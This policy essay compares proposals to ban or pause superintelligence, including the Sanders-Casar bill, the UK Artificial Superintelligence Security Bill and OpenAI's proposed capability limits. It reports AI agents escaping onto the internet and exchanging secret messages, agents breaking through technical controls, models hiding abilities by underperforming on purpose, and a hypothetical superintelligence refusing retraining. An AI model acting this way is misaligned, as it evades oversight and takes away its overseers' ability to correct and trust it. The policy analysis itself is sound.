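The *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep the prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. A superintelligence could fail this test even if its developers had proved it aligned, because scientists might not believe the proof. It could also fail if everyone believed the proof, because a system might be safe but not controllable if nobody could correct it or switch it off.

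Scientists often agree on claims they can't formally prove, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, so a theorem about formal proof wouldn't make the condition impossible to meet. It would be impossible only if no evidence could persuade most scientists. The statement also doesn't specify who counts as a scientist or how much dissent would defeat a "broad" consensus. If one expert with Yampolskiy's views could block consensus, the ban would probably be permanent.

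The condition about public support would let people refuse a superintelligence that every expert considered safe, because they didn't want to live alongside one. Claims about alignment don't explain why people should have that right, so supporters also need a premise about consent, such as Häggström's view that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without asking them.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, published in November 2025, would limit the scale of AI training and stop research that leads toward superintelligence. The training limits would apply whether or not a particular model would turn out aligned. The halt is meant to last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, international conflict and malicious use. Solving alignment would therefore not be enough, since a superintelligence that faithfully served one government might still start a war.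 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI. They announced it on September 3, 2026, in a press release (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). They unveiled it later that month, with a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce it, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

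The pause ends when the new regulator is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This could happen without any progress on alignment, since Congress could set up the agency within a year or two and the agency could then publish its rules. The protection these rules gave would depend on the standard of evidence. Sanders and Casar write in their summary that the reviews should "ensure" safe and secure development. If the regulator took this to mean certainty, it would never approve anything, but it might approve almost everything if it accepted good behavior in tests.

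The permanent ban has no such review. It covers systems that match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the US government. Neither part of the definition mentions a system's goals or behavior, so the new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence a company built, even an aligned one.

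The two documents also differ on which systems the ban covers. In the press release it applies to those that "surpass human intelligence", while in the summary it also applies to those that only match human performance. Under the summary's definition, the pause would end only for weaker systems, because a model that reached human level across a broad range of tasks would be permanently illegal even if the regulator had reviewed it and found it safe. The press release's wording would let companies build somewhat more capable systems after the pause.

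The sponsors cite lack of control as their reason for the ban. Sanders wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control", and Casar those "too powerful to control". But the ban would still apply if a developer could show that people had full control of a superintelligence, because lack of control isn't part of the definition. The sponsors' reason justifies the ban only if no system that capable could ever be controlled, which is Yampolskiy's position.

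According to the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the public learned in July that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had gotten onto the internet on their own and sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages, and that the company had taken nearly two weeks to notice. This is good evidence that companies don't have their systems under control now, and a strong reason for a pause, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody ever will.

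The sponsors also say they are holding companies to their own promises. Meta and OpenAI had said they would stop development if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely, and Anthropic had said it would pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. These promises all allowed work to resume once the safeguards were good enough. The pause is similar, but the permanent ban goes much further than those promises.

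### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the British bill on September 8, 2026, under a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer (ControlAI, *UK ASI Draft Bill*). The full text of a May 2026 draft is public as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes a definition of superintelligence from Sobel's bill that is almost word for word the one in the May draft, and it describes the same main measures, though some details may have changed.

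Clause 3 of the draft defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously harm national security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention how intelligent the system must be. A system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks would almost certainly qualify, but so might a much narrower system that was only good at breaking into military computers.

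A developer probably could not exclude an aligned superintelligence from the definition by arguing that it would never do any damage, because the definition depends on what a system can do. Similarly, a trained soldier is able to kill people, however peaceful their intentions. The argument would be stronger for a system that was physically or mathematically unable to act against the authorities, but it would then depend on the system's limits rather than its goals.

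Under clause 7, it is a crime to intentionally develop a superintelligence or to recklessly risk developing one. Someone charged with doing it intentionally can't defend themselves by showing that they meant to produce benefits "of any kind", or that they followed a voluntary code for reducing the risks. Proof that the system was aligned wouldn't be a defense either, and the clause doesn't need to exclude it, because building the system is a crime whether or not it is aligned.

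In cases of reckless development, clause 8 lets a court consider a developer's extra precautions, except to the extent that they were meant to manage the risks from a superintelligence rather than to prevent its development. If a company removes hacking manuals from its training data so that its model won't learn to attack computer networks, that precaution counts in its favor. A company that lets its model learn whatever it can but keeps it in a sealed data center gets no credit for the data center, even if it is secure. Most alignment work would presumably be excluded too, since its purpose is to make a powerful system safe.

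Such work could still affect the punishment, because a court must consider any steps the offender took to limit or mitigate the risk of developing or operating a superintelligence. Individuals face up to life in prison. Companies face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court must also order the forfeited model destroyed unless it is needed as evidence.

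The draft also restricts abilities and research that could lead to superintelligence. The government would have to set rules to prevent significant improvements in four abilities:

- attacking computer systems
- manipulating people into harmful actions
- acquiring money
- developing dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons

Before restricting weaker systems, ministers would have to explain how each precaution would reduce a specific danger and why the rules went no further than necessary. They would have to review this explanation at least every six months, and new evidence could lead them to loosen the restrictions. The ban on superintelligence requires no such review, and no clause provides for lifting it in response to evidence.

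Another clause could make the missing evidence harder to get. The draft forbids work on AI systems that do a substantial part of AI research by themselves, including the design of training and evaluation methods. This seems to cover alignment research. One of the more optimistic plans for solving alignment is to leave much of the work to trustworthy AI systems, but under this clause a person would have to approve their methods and aims in advance at every important stage. Supporters of the bill would say that an AI able to improve alignment methods on its own could also improve AI in general, which is the danger they want to prevent. Still, the rule would block one way of learning enough to make a permanent ban unnecessary.

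Sobel's argument is weaker than his bill requires. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House, he writes that nobody will control a superintelligence built with "anything resembling today's technical methods". He also quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligence yet. Both points support a ban that lasts until there are better methods. In his speech to the Commons, quoted by Out-Law, Sobel said that no company, government or individual "knows how" to keep superintelligence under human control. That is a reason to wait until someone does, but the May draft has no clause covering what happens then.

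Bills like this rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles, was set for November 13. That debate apparently didn't happen that day, since Davies (2026) described a November 19 debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence" in the November 19 debate.

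### The government's refusal

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on September 11 asking him to support the bill. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan. The government did not rule out narrower measures against risks to national security, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

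The day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, set out the government's view of the danger to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). He said that agents had broken through technical controls over the summer, and that in one case hundreds of them had coordinated for several days. He added that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented these incidents. If so, the incidents support stricter security more than they support a ban. But these agents were much less capable than a superintelligence, and a safeguard that would have stopped them might not stop a system that understood the safeguard better than its designers did. Narayan also warned of significant risks to the public if capabilities advance faster than the means of controlling them.

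A few weeks later, at the Labour Party conference, he gave another reason for refusing. He said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centers to build one and its copyright law makes it illegal to train a leading language model there, so he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026), thinks he overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material exposes a company to lawsuits from copyright owners but is unlikely to be a crime, and training on licensed material is legal.

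The condition for lifting this arrangement is odd for a ban on superintelligence, because a company that paid enough copyright owners and found enough electricity could go ahead whether or not its system was aligned. The government is also working to remove the second obstacle. Breese reports official forecasts that British data center capacity will grow from about 1.6 gigawatts in 2024 to between 3.3 and 6.3 gigawatts by 2030.

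### Limits that companies could pass

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies could go beyond each limit by showing they had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

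This would apply the demonstration requirement one step at a time. It is close to what Barrett and colleagues recommend for unprecedented systems, if each step is small enough for evidence from the last one to remain relevant. If nobody could ever show adequate safeguards beyond some level, the agreement would become a permanent ban at that level. But "adequate" could mean almost anything, and companies that want to pass a limit have a reason to interpret it generously. Under the May draft of the British bill, following such an agreement would be no defense for a company that intentionally built a superintelligence, because clause 7 specifically excludes voluntary commitments.

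The suggested measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number is better. Like the definitions in the bills, perplexity measures ability, not alignment. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thinks it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that most worries Cohen and colleagues. If Kaplan is right, a model could become much more dangerous without anyone having to demonstrate anything, because it would not have reached the next limit.

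### The argument each proposal needs

| Proposal | Could an aligned superintelligence become legal? | What would end the restriction | Argument it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Yes, if people could also control it | Scientific consensus and public support | Unprovability with a standard of strong evidence, plus a premise about consent |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Yes | Development without risk of extinction, conflict or misuse | Likelihood |
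| Sanders and Casar's pause | Not applicable, because of their permanent ban | A regulator with rules and reviews | Unprovability, with a standard the regulator chooses |
| Sanders and Casar's ban | No | Only a new law | Unachievability, or an objection to the capability itself |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (May draft) | No | Only a new law | Unachievability, or an objection to the capability itself |
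| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes | Adequate safeguards at each limit | Unprovability with whatever standard "adequate" implies |

The argument from unachievability would justify both permanent bans if alignment and control were impossible. The sponsors mostly argue that nobody has control now or knows how to get it. Unless they defend the stronger claim that alignment and control are impossible, they have to explain why the law should forbid a superintelligence that might be aligned.

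### Why forbid a system that might be good

One defense of banning dangerous capabilities is that laws often restrict something measurable because nobody can measure what matters. Police can't check how well someone would have driven, so they check the driver's alcohol level. The limit catches some people who would have driven home safely, but it is still worth having if it prevents enough accidents. Similarly, a government could ban dangerous capabilities because it can't distinguish the systems that would misuse them from the ones that wouldn't. This defense depends on alignment being unprovable, so it would lose its force if someone found a reliable test of alignment. It therefore supports a ban with a lifting condition better than a permanent one.

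It also assumes that capability is easier to measure than alignment. This is partly true, because a model that breaks into a secure network has shown that it can. But a model can also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose. To establish that a system could not overthrow the government, a regulator needs evidence that it lacks the ability, and evidence of absence is hard to get for alignment too. The British draft partly avoids this problem by restricting earlier abilities and monitoring the supply of computing power, which inspectors can count.

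A different defense is that the capability is dangerous whatever the system's goals are now. The owners of an aligned superintelligence could retrain it, and so could anyone who stole it. Sanders and Casar anticipate this by including in their definition systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. They compare their penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons, which governments don't let even well-meaning private citizens keep. The comparison leaves out benefits that a superintelligence might offer and a bomb wouldn't, such as a cure for cancer.

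An aligned superintelligence might also protect itself from thieves and refuse to let them retrain it. But a system able to do that could probably refuse its makers too, so people would have to trust it to continue to make good decisions. That would do little to reassure those who want to keep control.

Some people would object to such a system even if they were sure it would stay aligned. They think people should govern themselves, and that nobody should build a machine able to displace an elected government, however well it would rule. Their reason for a permanent ban would hold even if alignment were achievable and provable, but they have to say that self-government is worth more than whatever the superintelligence could have done, possibly including saving a great many lives. Neither bill's sponsors have made that argument in full, though Sobel comes close when he tells MPs that "we need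 to take back control".

Parliament can repeal even a permanent ban, so a defender could also argue that the lack of a lifting condition matters little in Britain. But the bill would also require ministers to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide. The May draft lists what the treaty should contain, including inspections and ways to induce other countries to join, but has no provision for how it might end. Once such a treaty was in force, Britain could lift its ban only by repealing its own law and either leaving the treaty or persuading the other countries to change it.
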